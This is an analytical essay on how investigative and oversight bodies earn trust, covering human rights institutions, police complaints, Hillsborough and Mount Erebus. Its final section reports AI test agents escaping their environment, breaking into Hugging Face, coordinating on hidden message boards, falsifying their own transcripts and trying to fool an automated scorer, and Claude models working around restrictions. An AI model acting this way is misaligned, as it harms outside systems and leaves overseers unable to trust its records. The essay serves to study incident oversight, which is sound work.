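Welch studied 153 countries between 1981 and 2007 to see whether having an institution makes a government keep its promise not to torture. Among countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, those with an institution were substantially less likely to be among the worst offenders. Welch argues that this is because police usually torture in secret, and an institution supplies information that campaigners and courts can use.

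In a note to the article, Welch starts instead with a country that already has an institution and has it ratify the treaty. The model then predicts more torture. An invented example shows how the same model can produce both results. Suppose the chance of severe torture is 30% in countries with neither the treaty nor an institution, 45% with the treaty alone, 25% with an institution alone, and 35% with both. Adding an institution to the treaty lowers the chance from 45% to 35%, while adding the treaty to an institution raises it from 25% to 35%.

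Welch defends the first comparison because most countries ratified the treaty before they founded an institution, and it is the right comparison for the question. But ratifying a treaty probably does not make police torture more people. More likely, the countries that ratified differed in some way the model missed, and that difference could also distort the result for institutions. Welch also found that independent courts had a larger effect on torture than anything else in the model, including human rights institutions.

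### Counting the safeguards

Cole and Ramirez sorted institutions into broad types: classic ombudsmen, human rights commissions, and human rights ombudsmen, which combine the two roles. All three types appeared to help reduce torture, so a government could learn little from these results about what to write into the law.

*What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* addresses that gap with much finer detail. Linos and Pegram took the 22 formal safeguards, such as protection from dismissal and the power to compel evidence, that they had already recorded in 107 countries, and asked whether institutions with more of them performed better. They measured performance by each institution's accreditation grade and by a survey of 36 experts. Their data also covered each country's political system, human rights record, income, trade and armed conflicts, since a rich country at peace might have both a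 better law and an easier job for its commission.

They found that formal safeguards had a large benefit even in authoritarian states and countries in transition, and this result did not depend much on where they drew the line between regimes. They found similar patterns when they compared stable democracies, meaning those that scored above five on a scale from −10 to 10, with all other countries.

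A dictator may have reason to respect an ombudsman's legal powers. Rulers who cannot rely on elections or a free press have trouble finding out what their officials are doing, and an ombudsman can tell them. Evgeny Finkel has written of an "authoritarian advantage" for ombudsmen, in an article comparing Poland and Russia. A law that lets investigators demand files from a provincial police chief may therefore work quite well in a dictatorship, as long as the files do not implicate the ruler or those close to him.

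### Peru, Chile and the value of complaints

Linos and Pegram found that the authority to handle individual complaints was particularly useful among the powers they studied. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* attributes this to the broad support that complaint handling creates. It compares Peru's ombudsman, which can investigate complaints, with Chile's institution, which has no general power to do so.

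Peru's office opened in 1996 under Alberto Fujimori, who had shut down Congress four years earlier, and it survived his government. It took up everyday grievances against public offices as well as more dangerous ones. It documented sterilisations that state health workers had carried out without proper consent, and it helped free hundreds of people wrongly convicted of terrorism.

Handling routine complaints helps to protect the investigators who take on the police or the army. Most people came to the office because they wanted a pension or a school place, not to oppose the government, and someone there read their file and telephoned the ministry. A politician who proposes to close such an office has to explain the decision to everyone it has helped, and to members of Congress who send their own constituents there. An institution that mostly writes reports may have admirers at universities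 and in foreign embassies, but a government can usually annoy them without much risk.

Several facts complicate the comparison with Chile. Chile's institution began work in 2010, in a settled democracy with stronger courts, so the two offices faced very different threats. Peru's office also had money from foreign donors in its early years, which may have protected it too. Although Chile's institution cannot settle ordinary complaints, the law lets it go to court over torture and a few other grave crimes. During the mass protests that began in October 2019, its observers visited police stations and hospitals, and it brought more than 2,000 criminal complaints on behalf of people who said that the police or soldiers had injured or mistreated them.

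Events in Peru have since shown that public support does not protect an institution from every kind of attack. In May 2023 Congress chose Josué Gutiérrez, a party leader's former lawyer, as ombudsman over the objections of human rights groups. Congress already had the right to choose the ombudsman, so it did not need to close the office or cut its powers.

### Malaysia, the Philippines and promotional work

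A second pair of countries, Malaysia and the Philippines, differ in how much their laws emphasize promotional mandates, such as education and advice to the government. Malaysia's Human Rights Commission, SUHAKAM, opened in 2000. Its founding Act lists education and advice on legislation first among its functions, and inquiries into complaints last. In the Philippines, the first power the 1987 constitution gives the Commission on Human Rights is to investigate violations, with or without a complaint.

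SUHAKAM, Malaysia's human rights commission, has to report to parliament every year, but members first debated one of its annual reports in December 2019, almost two decades after it opened. Its most consequential work has arguably been its investigation into the disappearance of Raymond Koh, a Christian pastor, in 2017. SUHAKAM concluded in 2019 that the police's Special Branch had abducted him, and in 2025 the High Court held the government and police officers liable.

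Investigations also make enemies. In September 2017, while the Philippine commission was looking into killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs, the lower house voted by 119 to 32 to give it a budget of 1,000 pesos, about $20, for the following year. After a public outcry and resistance from the Senate, the lower house backed down within weeks. The reversal fits the idea that investigative work wins a body defenders, but the cut was so extreme that people might have objected even if they had never thought about the commission before. An ordinary cut of 30% might have gone through with little notice.

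Both pairs help show how legal design could affect performance, but neither can show that a particular clause caused a particular result, because the countries differed in so many other ways. For example, the statistics show that institutions with a complaints mandate tend to do better, and the history of Peru's office suggests how the mandate could have that effect.

### Why the correlation may exaggerate the effect of the law

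The accreditation grade is a questionable measure of performance in a study of legal safeguards, because the accreditation committee reads the law before awarding the grade. If the law and actual conduct counted equally towards the grade, varied by the same amount and were unrelated, the correlation between the law and the grade would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. That would look like strong evidence for legal safeguards even though they had no effect on conduct. If the law counted for only a quarter of the grade, the correlation would still be about 0.32.

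The committee gives some weight to conduct. In 2015 it called the Palestinian commission effective despite its concern that no primary legislation supported the commission, and in 2017 GANHRI's leadership issued a practice note on how to assess an institution's performance. The grade therefore only partly reflects the law, though nobody can say exactly how much.

The expert survey helps because experts can judge an institution by what it has done. But 36 people cannot know 107 institutions well. If each knew three of them closely, there would be about one informed opinion per institution. For the rest, an expert would have to rely on reputation, and the accreditation grade is the easiest part of that to look up. The survey and the grades may therefore agree partly because the grades influenced the experts.

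Even with better measures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of a well-meaning government, because such governments tend both to write stronger laws and to leave their institutions alone. In the invented example below, 50 of 100 governments are willing to let an institution work and the rest are not. Whatever the law says, four-fifths of institutions are effective under willing governments and one-fifth are effective under unwilling ones.

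| | Willing government | Unwilling government | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective institutions with a strong law** | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| **Effective institutions with a weak law** | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Institutions with strong laws succeed more than twice as often as those without, but the law makes no difference when willing and unwilling governments are considered separately. Researchers can't directly observe which governments are willing. They can observe income, elections and wars, but these are only rough guides to willingness.

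The best evidence against this objection comes from authoritarian states. Few autocrats sincerely want their police investigated, so comparing autocracies with one another should remove much of the difference in governments' willingness to be investigated. Some difference remains, because some autocrats want foreign aid or trade badly enough to tolerate a working commission.

It is less likely that effective institutions persuaded their governments to give them better laws. This does happen, and the commission in Mauritius has drafted the bill that would protect its own members. However, Linos and Pegram recorded the safeguards in each institution's founding law, which was written before the institution began work. But that law may be out of date by the time anyone rates the institution.

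### Laws written under outside pressure

One way around this problem is to study countries that strengthened their laws under outside pressure. *Explaining institutional strength* (Lacatus, 2019) rated institutions in 50 states in and around the European Union from 1994 to 2017, using 11 indicators, each on a four-point scale. The indicators covered safeguards that help an institution last and safeguards that help it enforce its mandate. The strongest predictor of improvement was the EU's practice of attaching conditions to membership. GANHRI membership was also associated with stronger institutions, mainly in the safeguards that help them last. New democracies tended to secure their institutions against later governments, though this effect was only marginally significant.

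Lacatus did not measure whether the stronger institutions achieved more. But the results show that some governments passed a good law to get into the EU, so a good law is not always a sign of good intentions. If these governments' institutions also performed better, that would be stronger evidence that the law itself helped. However, the EU asked candidates to improve their courts and much else at the same time. A fall in police abuse might therefore be due more to the judges than to the ombudsman, particularly given the large effect Welch found for independent courts.

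Hungary and Poland show that institutions with strong laws can perform very differently. By Lacatus's account, both countries' ombudsmen were among the strongest in Europe by legal design, though Lacatus saw some weak points in Hungary's newer law. Both offices kept that formal strength while their governments changed the legal system in ways that violated human rights. Adam Bodnar, Poland's ombudsman from 2015 to 2021, publicly fought the government over the independence of judges. Hungary's commissioner said so little about migrants, minorities and other politically sensitive issues that GANHRI downgraded the office to B status in 2022. Bodnar's secure post protected him when he chose to speak out, but no law could have made Hungary's commissioner do the same.

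### Which powers go with less torture

More recent research compares institutions' powers, rather than their accreditation grades, with how much their governments torture. It draws on constitutions, statutes, and the institutions' own reports and websites. Governments torture less where the institution can publish its findings, and also where it can punish offenders.

This supports Linos and Pegram's general claim that powers matter, using an outcome that is not a grade from an accreditation committee. It does not confirm their finding about complaints, because it points to other powers. The two findings might be compatible if complaints bring an institution evidence and defenders, and publication then lets other people act on what it learns. But the evidence is still a correlation, and a government that tortures less has less to fear from letting an institution publish.

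A more convincing test would follow the same institution before and after its law changed, and compare it with similar institutions whose laws stayed the same. Lacatus's yearly ratings already show when many of the European laws changed. Researchers still lack a measure of performance that does not depend on the law or the institution's reputation, such as the share of randomly chosen complaints of police violence in which investigators interviewed the victim and obtained the custody records. If that share rose after an institution gained the power to compel evidence, but not at the comparison institutions, the new power would be the most likely explanation.

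## The trust of victims and the public

Victims who do not trust an investigative body may refuse to talk to it, so trust affects the evidence it collects as well as how people receive its report. People can also misplace their trust, because most judge investigators by reputation or by whether they like the result.

### Who investigates the police

In an Arizona survey, only 36% of respondents, and 23% of African Americans, had confidence in a police department investigating a shooting by its own officer, and 53% of respondents preferred a new statewide agency (ASU News, *ASU survey finds majority favor creating independent agency to examine police shootings*, 2022). The survey doesn't show whether an outside investigator would change what people believe.

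*Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,503 American adults. They read about a fictional Officer Jones, who had sworn at someone, or used a taser or a gun, while serving an arrest warrant. Each person got one of six versions at random. In two, only the police chief announced a finding. In the other four, a civilian review board, which involves outsiders in handling complaints against police, had also investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief.

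Mentioning a board raised people's belief that the investigation was fair by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.12, so a large average benefit is unlikely. However, people who strongly disliked the police did find the process fairer when a board was mentioned. Trust in the chief barely changed when the board agreed with the chief, and fell by about 0.4 points when it disagreed. Disagreement also reduced trust in the board.

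Respondents also had to say whether the officer had acted appropriately. The table shows the share who thought he had not.

| What the respondent read | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Chief alone clears the officer** | 39% | 14% |
| **Chief and board both clear him** | 28% | 12% |
| **Chief clears him, board finds misconduct** | 69% | 39% |
| **Chief alone finds misconduct** | 92% | 82% |
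| **Chief and board both find misconduct** | 95% | 84% |
| **Chief finds misconduct, board clears him** | 70% | 34% |

When the chief and the board disagreed, most Democrats sided with whichever had found misconduct and most Republicans with whichever had not, as Schiff and colleagues emphasise. But the board also changed many minds in both parties. When it contradicted a chief who had cleared the officer, the share who thought the officer had acted wrongly rose by 30 percentage points among Democrats and 25 among Republicans. People apparently learned from the board even as they came to trust it less. Their lower trust may have been reasonable, since at least one of two investigators who contradict each other must be wrong.

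The respondents read only a few sentences, which gave no reasons for either finding. In an unfinished draft, *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations* (2023), Ba, Kaplan and colleagues gave residents of New York, Chicago and Philadelphia information from real cases. Residents trusted the police less after seeing how few complaints led to a finding of misconduct or to discipline. Detailed accounts of how investigators had handled complaints left a better impression. The loss of trust seems justified, because these cities almost never imposed serious discipline even when investigators had confirmed a complaint. An oversight body may lose trust if it honestly publishes such figures.

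### Winning a case and being treated fairly

According to the theory of procedural justice, which the psychologist Tom Tyler did much to develop, people will accept even an unfavourable decision if the authority listened to them, stayed neutral and showed them respect. Ombudsmen are a good test of the theory because complainants usually want something specific, such as a refund. Ombuds Research's *Book review* of a study by the legal scholar Naomi Creutzfeldt notes that, according to ombudsmen's own annual reports, a complainant's overall experience depends on the result.

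Creutzfeldt and Bradford (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, surveyed 1,306 people who had recently used one of five British ombudsmen. About half (51%) were willing to accept the outcome. With other factors held at their average, the estimated chance of acceptance was 85% for people who had won and 28% for people who had lost. For people who thought the process much fairer than average it was 91%, and for those who thought it much less fair, 17%. ("Much" here means one standard deviation.)

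Some of the apparent effect of fair treatment may be an effect of winning, because people who win tend to think the process was fair. The result alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in how fair people found the process. This makes it hard to conclude that fair treatment matters at least as much as winning. Creutzfeldt and Bradford also warn that their survey cannot establish causes, and only 17% of the people they contacted replied.

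Experiments can separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of its outcome by assigning procedures at random. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports 27 main experiments in Sweden. In nine of them, school classes received an average of $290 each and had to choose between giving it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a class celebration. The researchers varied how each class decided, for example by a direct vote or through representatives. Whether pupils got the result they wanted affected their acceptance of the decision far more than the procedure did.

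A better procedure has a limited effect on whether people accept a decision, because it must first convince them that the process is fair, and that belief must then make them more willing to accept the decision. If a hearing persuades an extra 10% of complainants that the process is fair, and that belief makes a person 40 percentage points more likely to accept the decision, the hearing raises acceptance by only 4 points (10% × 40).

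The Swedish results may understate how much a bereaved family values being heard, because deciding how to spend a class's money is very different from finding out how someone's child died. In other experiments, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians who listened and explained themselves gained more acceptance than those who simply followed majority opinion. But people who didn't get the decision they wanted rarely believed anyone had listened. An ombudsman who rejects a complaint could therefore answer each of the complainant's main points in the decision, so the complainant can check that someone considered them.

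Listening to victims and relatives can make a finding more accurate when they know something the investigators do not or have noticed a weak argument. An investigator's courtesy towards them, however, is not evidence that the finding is correct.

### Hillsborough before 2012

After the crush at Hillsborough in April 1989, the government asked Lord Justice Taylor to hold an inquiry. He reported within four months that the main reason for the disaster was a failure of police control. Many bereaved relatives later told Jones that Taylor "got it right" (*The patronising disposition of unaccountable power*, 2017). But senior police officers continued to blame drunken fans, and much of the public believed them. In 1991 the inquests ended with verdicts of accidental death.

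Taylor's report was accurate, but many people did not believe its main finding. It still led the top two divisions of English football to move to all-seater stadiums, as he had recommended. It did much less to settle who was to blame, and families spent more than 20 years defending the reputations of the dead. More care on Taylor's part would have made little difference, because the police had a motive to dispute his conclusions and the government did not make them stop.

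The inquests also excluded evidence about events after 3.15 pm, because pathologists had advised the coroner that all the victims were beyond recovery by then. Families who wanted to know about the rescue disputed this. The High Court accepted the cut-off, and so did Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, who reviewed the evidence in 1997–98. Their agreement added little, because they relied on the same medical opinion as the coroner.

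Stuart-Smith lost the families' confidence almost at once. At his first meeting with them, he asked a bereaved father whether more people were coming and added, "It's not like Liverpool fans to turn up at the last minute." He later found no basis for a new inquiry. Officials had reached the same view before he started, and the Home Secretary had told colleagues that the public would not accept that conclusion from the Home Office.

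### The Hillsborough Independent Panel

In January 2010 the government appointed a panel of nine people, chaired by James Jones, the Bishop of Liverpool. Jones had led memorial services for the victims. The other members included a doctor, an archivist and Phil Scraton, a criminologist who had co-written a book accusing the authorities of denying the families justice. These appointments helped win the families' trust, but they also gave sceptics reason to suspect that the panel had already made up its mind.

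The Hillsborough Independent Panel (2012) dealt with that suspicion by publishing its evidence. It reviewed more than 450,000 pages and put most of the relevant material online. Much of the evidence against the police came from their own files, and readers could check it without having to trust Scraton or the bishop.

Members of the Hillsborough Independent Panel met the three main family groups on their first day of work and later contacted at least one relative of each person who had died. The panel's terms of reference required that families see the documents before the public did. On 12 September 2012 the panel presented its findings to the families in Liverpool's Anglican cathedral, with social workers on hand. Three people needed medical attention while they were hearing the medical evidence, so even welcome findings can be very painful to hear.

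Four days before the Hillsborough files were released, the chief constable of South Yorkshire privately proposed a web page that would amount to "the case for the defence". On the day of the release, he, the prime minister and the former editor of The Sun, which had printed the false allegations against fans, apologised to the families, according to BBC News' *Hillsborough files released* (2012).

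Relatives generally praised the panel when Jones interviewed them for his 2017 report. They may have been polite because he had chaired the panel, though he also printed their criticisms. They valued being heard, but they also got the finding they had wanted for 23 years, so we can't tell from their praise which mattered more. Taylor had also cleared the fans, but without the same effect on the public. The published documents and the apologies from people in power probably each explain part of the difference.

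The panel could explain what the documents added to public understanding, but it could not decide liability or overturn the inquests. It had no power to compel disclosure, so it could not overrule the football club's insurer, which refused to give up its right to keep legal documents private. On the medical evidence, the panel found that 41 of the 96 people who had died by the time it reported might have survived beyond 3.15 pm with the right treatment, but it could not say that any particular person would have lived.

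Other bodies had to act on what the panel found. The High Court quashed the old inquests, which allowed new ones to reach a verdict of unlawful killing in 2016. In 2019 a jury acquitted the police commander in charge of the match. In December 2025 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, published its own report. The IOPC's *Hillsborough investigation* says its findings about the police agree with the panel's.

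The IOPC found that 12 officers would have faced charges of gross misconduct, according to Morning Star's *Hillsborough report finds 12 officers would have faced gross misconduct cases* (2025). None can now face disciplinary proceedings, because the law bars them for officers who left the police before 15 December 2017. Margaret Aspinall, whose son James died, acknowledged the investigators' hard work but could not accept that nobody had been held accountable, according to The Guardian's *Hillsborough families say ‘we’ll never get justice’ as police escape punishment* (2025).

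Some relatives had also complained to Jones that the panel had not looked closely enough at West Midlands Police, the outside force that first investigated the disaster. Their complaint had merit, as the IOPC later called that force's investigation "wholly unsatisfactory and inexplicably narrow".

### Earning trust during an investigation

The European Court of Human Rights requires investigators of suspicious deaths to involve the next of kin. Investigators can let families suggest questions and see evidence early without giving them a veto over the findings. A veto would make the report less valuable to everyone else, because outsiders could not tell what the investigators themselves had concluded.

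Families can also help an investigative body correct its mistakes. In February 1989 a cargo door tore off a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Hawaii, and nine passengers died. The NTSB first concluded that the door had not been properly latched. Kevin and Susan Campbell, whose son Lee had died, studied the board's documents and argued that an electrical fault had opened the door. After salvagers recovered the door from the seabed, the board issued a new report in 1992 attributing the accident to a faulty switch or wiring. Admitting the error was embarrassing, but it gave outsiders good reason to believe that the board would revise its findings in response to new evidence.

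Unexplained delays cause suspicion. Ba and colleagues found that complaints against American police sometimes took more than a year to resolve, despite rules that required faster decisions, and that cities gave little explanation. A body that expects to miss a deadline can say which test or witness it is waiting for and set a new date. It should not publish tentative conclusions just to have something to announce, because it may later have to withdraw them.

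Publishing disagreements is riskier. The experiment with Officer Jones suggests that open disagreement reduces trust, but hiding it would make a report look more certain than it is. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his appendix. The appendix contrasted engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle, about 1 in 100, with managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Feynman gave readers reasons for his dissent that they could assess, while the respondents in the experiment were not given such reasons.

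### Building a reputation from nothing

People who have been let down want to see results before they trust anyone. Danny Gordon, whose nephew Kevin died at Hillsborough, told the new investigators, "You start prosecuting police officers and I'll trust you." Peru's ombudsman likewise attracted more complaints by handling earlier ones well. Legal independence may not be enough to persuade people to bring complaints. A Canadian survey, *Policing the Police*, found that most respondents wanted investigators from outside the police, yet few would take a complaint to the existing civilian agency.

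A new body has no track record, but it can gain some credibility from respected members. They help most when they have a reputation to lose and are willing to resign publicly if someone interferes, as Feynman's threat implied. A famous member who rarely attends makes people trust the body more without making it more credible. Open methods, such as the publication of the Hillsborough documents, are a better substitute for a track record than respected members are.

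An early finding against a powerful party can also change minds quickly. An outsider might think there is a 50% chance that a new commission is independent of the army, and expect an independent commission to condemn guilty soldiers 90% of the time and a dependent one only 10% of the time. A single finding against the army would then raise the chance that the commission is independent to 90%. But if the accused are junior soldiers whom the army is willing to sacrifice, a dependent commission might condemn them half the time, and the finding would raise the chance only to 64%. Outsiders should therefore consider how much a finding damaged the people in power. Indonesia's commission contradicted the army's account of the killings at Liquiçá, which was stronger evidence of independence than blaming two soldiers would have been.

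### A popular finding that was wrong

On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. The chief accident inspector mainly blamed the pilots. A royal commission led by a judge, Peter Mahon, concluded in 1981 that the main cause was the airline's decision to change the flight path in the aircraft's computer without telling the crew. He also accused airline executives of telling "an orchestrated litany of lies" to conceal the company's mistakes.

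Many New Zealanders admired Mahon for standing up to a state-owned airline. But in 1983 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, held that he had lacked evidence of a conspiracy and had not given the executives he accused a fair chance to respond. It did not overturn his finding about the cause of the crash.

Mahon was trusted on both findings, but he had much better evidence for one than for the other. The airline's records showed the change to the flight path, whereas the accusation of a conspiracy depended heavily on his judgement of witnesses. If he had put that accusation to the executives before publishing it, they could have shown him where his evidence was weak. British inquiries commonly send warning letters to people they may criticise, to find such weaknesses before they publish.

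## An AI investigation by consent: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The United States has no accident board for AI, so OpenAI chose the outside investigators. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had no legal powers, so they could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

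### The terms

With OpenAI's agreement, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at the company's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

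The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs, or the full extent of the security damage. An air accident inquiry on similar terms could establish what the crew did but could not examine the airline's training or maintenance.

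METR had published a much more ambitious proposal the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would ask whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

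| What METR proposed | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| **Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour** | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not of the unreleased model behind the rest |
| **Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events** | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
| **Interviews with staff** | Conversations with nine researchers |
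| **Searches of training data for similar behaviour** | Out of scope |
| **Removing parts of the training data to see their effect** | Out of scope |
| **Weeks or months for a full investigation** | Six days on the premises |

OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model after the breach and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test an explanation of the model's behaviour by rerunning the model under controlled conditions.

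METR had also suggested that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. Its researchers did roughly that at OpenAI, but a fuller investigation would again need the company's consent.

### How the researchers got more evidence

On the first visit, the researchers received about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI staff had selected them, and added about 200 more on request. In their first draft, the researchers said they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because the rest would take time to assemble. The researchers accepted this as long as they could describe what might be missing.

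To measure the gap, they then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

On 12 August the company invited the researchers back to examine a fuller set of nearly 1,200 transcripts. It had found these with a simple search for agents that used the message board. When the researchers repeated their test, they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set.

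With a sample of that size, the true coverage could still be as low as about 95%, though even that would be very good. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test would not reveal an agent that was missing from both. It would have been difficult to remove agents consistently from more than 70,000 messages and files, many of which refer to each other, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried.

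An investigator without subpoena power can therefore have some leverage. A company that wants credit for an independent inquiry has a reason to avoid a published warning that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI may also have wanted a more accurate report. In either case, the researchers tested whether the organisation had sent them everything relevant, which Australia's Ombudsman failed to do over Robodebt. The researchers still could not extend the dates or the questions.

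The findings changed considerably on the third visit, when the researchers discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed a different command or result from the real one. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Cotra said in a New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express, that the team learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day on site. An inquiry limited to the two days OpenAI first offered would probably have missed both findings.

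### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, or 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to finish it, and about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The three researchers had 18 person-days on site, and Cotra said they stayed until ten each night.

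They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although instances of the same model had taken part in the breach. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of model use for free. That is nearly five times what the NTSB spends on an average case, so a public investigator would need a much larger budget to do the same work.

Wijk and colleagues disclosed several errors by the AI. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the agents' own view of their conduct. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers could check only part of the AI's analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

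The researchers also said they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model, since it had cooperated with other agents during the breach. They noticed no specific case of it lying, but were not confident they would have caught one.

These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. A researcher could check a report of a falsified command by opening the transcript, but could confirm a report of little or nothing only by repeating the search. Perhaps the most reassuring finding, that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans, depended on an overly charitable AI reader noticing the bad examples. The researchers acknowledged that there might be stronger examples.

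A different model could have read a random sample of the same transcripts as a check. OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential records to a competitor, but it could have run a publicly available model on its own computers. The researchers could then have read the passages where the two models disagreed, though both models might still have missed the same things.

### Control over the report

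OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on four drafts. It allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The researchers said that, apart from the cuts they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

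The researchers could study the records only at OpenAI's offices but did much of their writing elsewhere, and in several places they admitted that they had been unable to go back and confirm a detail. Outsiders cannot check those details either, because they have only excerpts. The Hillsborough panel, by contrast, put most of its relevant documents online.

In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate in future, and wrote that this "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". A list of redactions would not reveal this pressure. The researchers stood by their substantive conclusions.

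The footnote is honest and shows that any bias probably favours the company. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Access is probably the stronger influence, because METR cannot study unreleased models without it. The researchers' findings against OpenAI therefore deserve almost full weight, but the absence of other criticisms is little reassurance.

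### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a 37-page account of the whole incident, including the months before the attack. OpenAI admitted that it learned of the breach only a week later and that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

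Those signals began weeks before the main attack. Jackson and Ford (2026) note in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Another team found related evidence on 27 June, and an outage led to a security investigation on 5 July, six days before the attack.

Admissions as embarrassing as these are fairly credible. But the outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task. So nobody independent has checked the company's account of what its staff knew or tested whether its repairs will work. Forlini also points out that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. Hugging Face had already published a more technical account, with code and evidence from its own systems.

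Hugging Face's account is valuable because OpenAI did not control it. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the researchers saw in the transcripts that the agents lost access at that time.

The outside inquiry also corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers days before the attack. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and most of those whose reasoning the researchers analysed joined the attack to learn how to fool the scorer. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed that motive.

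### Critics and defenders

OpenAI said that the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry", and the researchers called it an excellent precedent. The researchers published quickly, four weeks after reaching the agreement, which is about as long as the NTSB took to publish its preliminary report on flight 1282. They also called their answers preliminary.

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said in the same New York Times article that the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more relevant to how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. His criticism carries extra weight because one of the three investigators works for him. OpenAI was still investigating at the time and may have had security reasons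 for keeping the subject out of a public report, but it could have let outsiders examine the evidence in confidence.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected the idea that trade secrets prevent proper access. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Experience with accident boards supports her, since the NTSB can inspect manufacturers' records without their consent and the law limits what the board may reveal. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a poor reason to restrict what investigators see, because the law can restrict what they publish instead.

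Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for inviting respected researchers but objected that a company with so much at stake had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. Cotra similarly wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. Calling the inquiry a precedent is therefore risky because the next company could give investigators six days, keep a right to redact, and say it was following accepted practice.

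### Anthropic's investigations of itself

Anthropic disclosed in July that some of its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. In September it announced that METR would investigate independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR would receive transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff could share confidential information with it. These terms are much closer to METR's proposal than OpenAI's were. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

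The agreement was useful even before Anthropic announced it. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found some that their July search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that the models attacked real targets because they appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It published the transcript of the case that worried it most, so outsiders could examine more of the raw evidence for that case than for any single agent in the OpenAI breach.

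Anthropic led the next inquiry itself. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), describes how Claude worked around restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website, among other things. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so its judgement about the impact is hard to check.

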